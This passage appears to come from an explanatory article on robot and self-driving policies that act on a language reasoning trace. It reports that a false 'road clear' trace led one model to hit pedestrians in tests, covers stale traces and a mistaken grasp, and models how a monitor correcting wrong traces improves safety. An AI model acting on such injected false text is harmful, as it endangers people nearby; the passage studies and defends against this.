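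Tests on real models show the same danger. The false "road clear" text made Alpamayo 1.5 hit pedestrians only because that model responds to what its trace means. Puthumanaillam and colleagues list this problem as a limitation of their method, because the better a policy follows language, the more reliably it carries out a wrong trace.

Their system can also follow an outdated trace. Qwen writes new text while the robot keeps moving, and in one recorded run the trace changed about once a second. The policy uses the latest trace that passed a check of format and length, so it keeps using the old one if a new one fails. A one-second delay matters little for an arm above a table, but a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in that time. The gripper can also hide the object being grasped. Qwen may then treat an uncertain grasp as complete, and the robot moves on with an empty gripper.

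Whether the dependence is worth this risk depends on how often the trace is right and how often someone can correct it. Let q be the share of traces that name the right action, and d the share of right actions when the policy acts directly from the image. Suppose a monitor catches and corrects a share c of the wrong traces and never disturbs a right one. A policy that always follows its trace then acts correctly with probability

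q + (1 − q) × c

If q is 90% and d is 95%, obeying the trace without a monitor loses five points. A monitor that corrects half of the wrong traces makes up the difference, and a better one makes obeying the trace the safer choice. The same monitor doesn't help a policy that ignores its trace. If a policy follows its trace in a fifth of cases, correcting half of the wrong traces gains one point instead of five. The benefit can be large on hard tasks, as in the earlier experiment where people corrected a robot's traces, if the policy's own traces are often wrong and a person has time to step in.

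A developer can make some decisions depend on the trace more than others. The trace could determine which object a robot picks up or which turn a car takes, where a person has time to check the choice. A separate system could control emergency braking using sensor data and not the trace. The car would then fail the strictest definition of faithfulness, but a false sentence in the trace could no longer stop it from braking for a pedestrian. The separate system should record each time it takes over, because the trace doesn't explain those actions.
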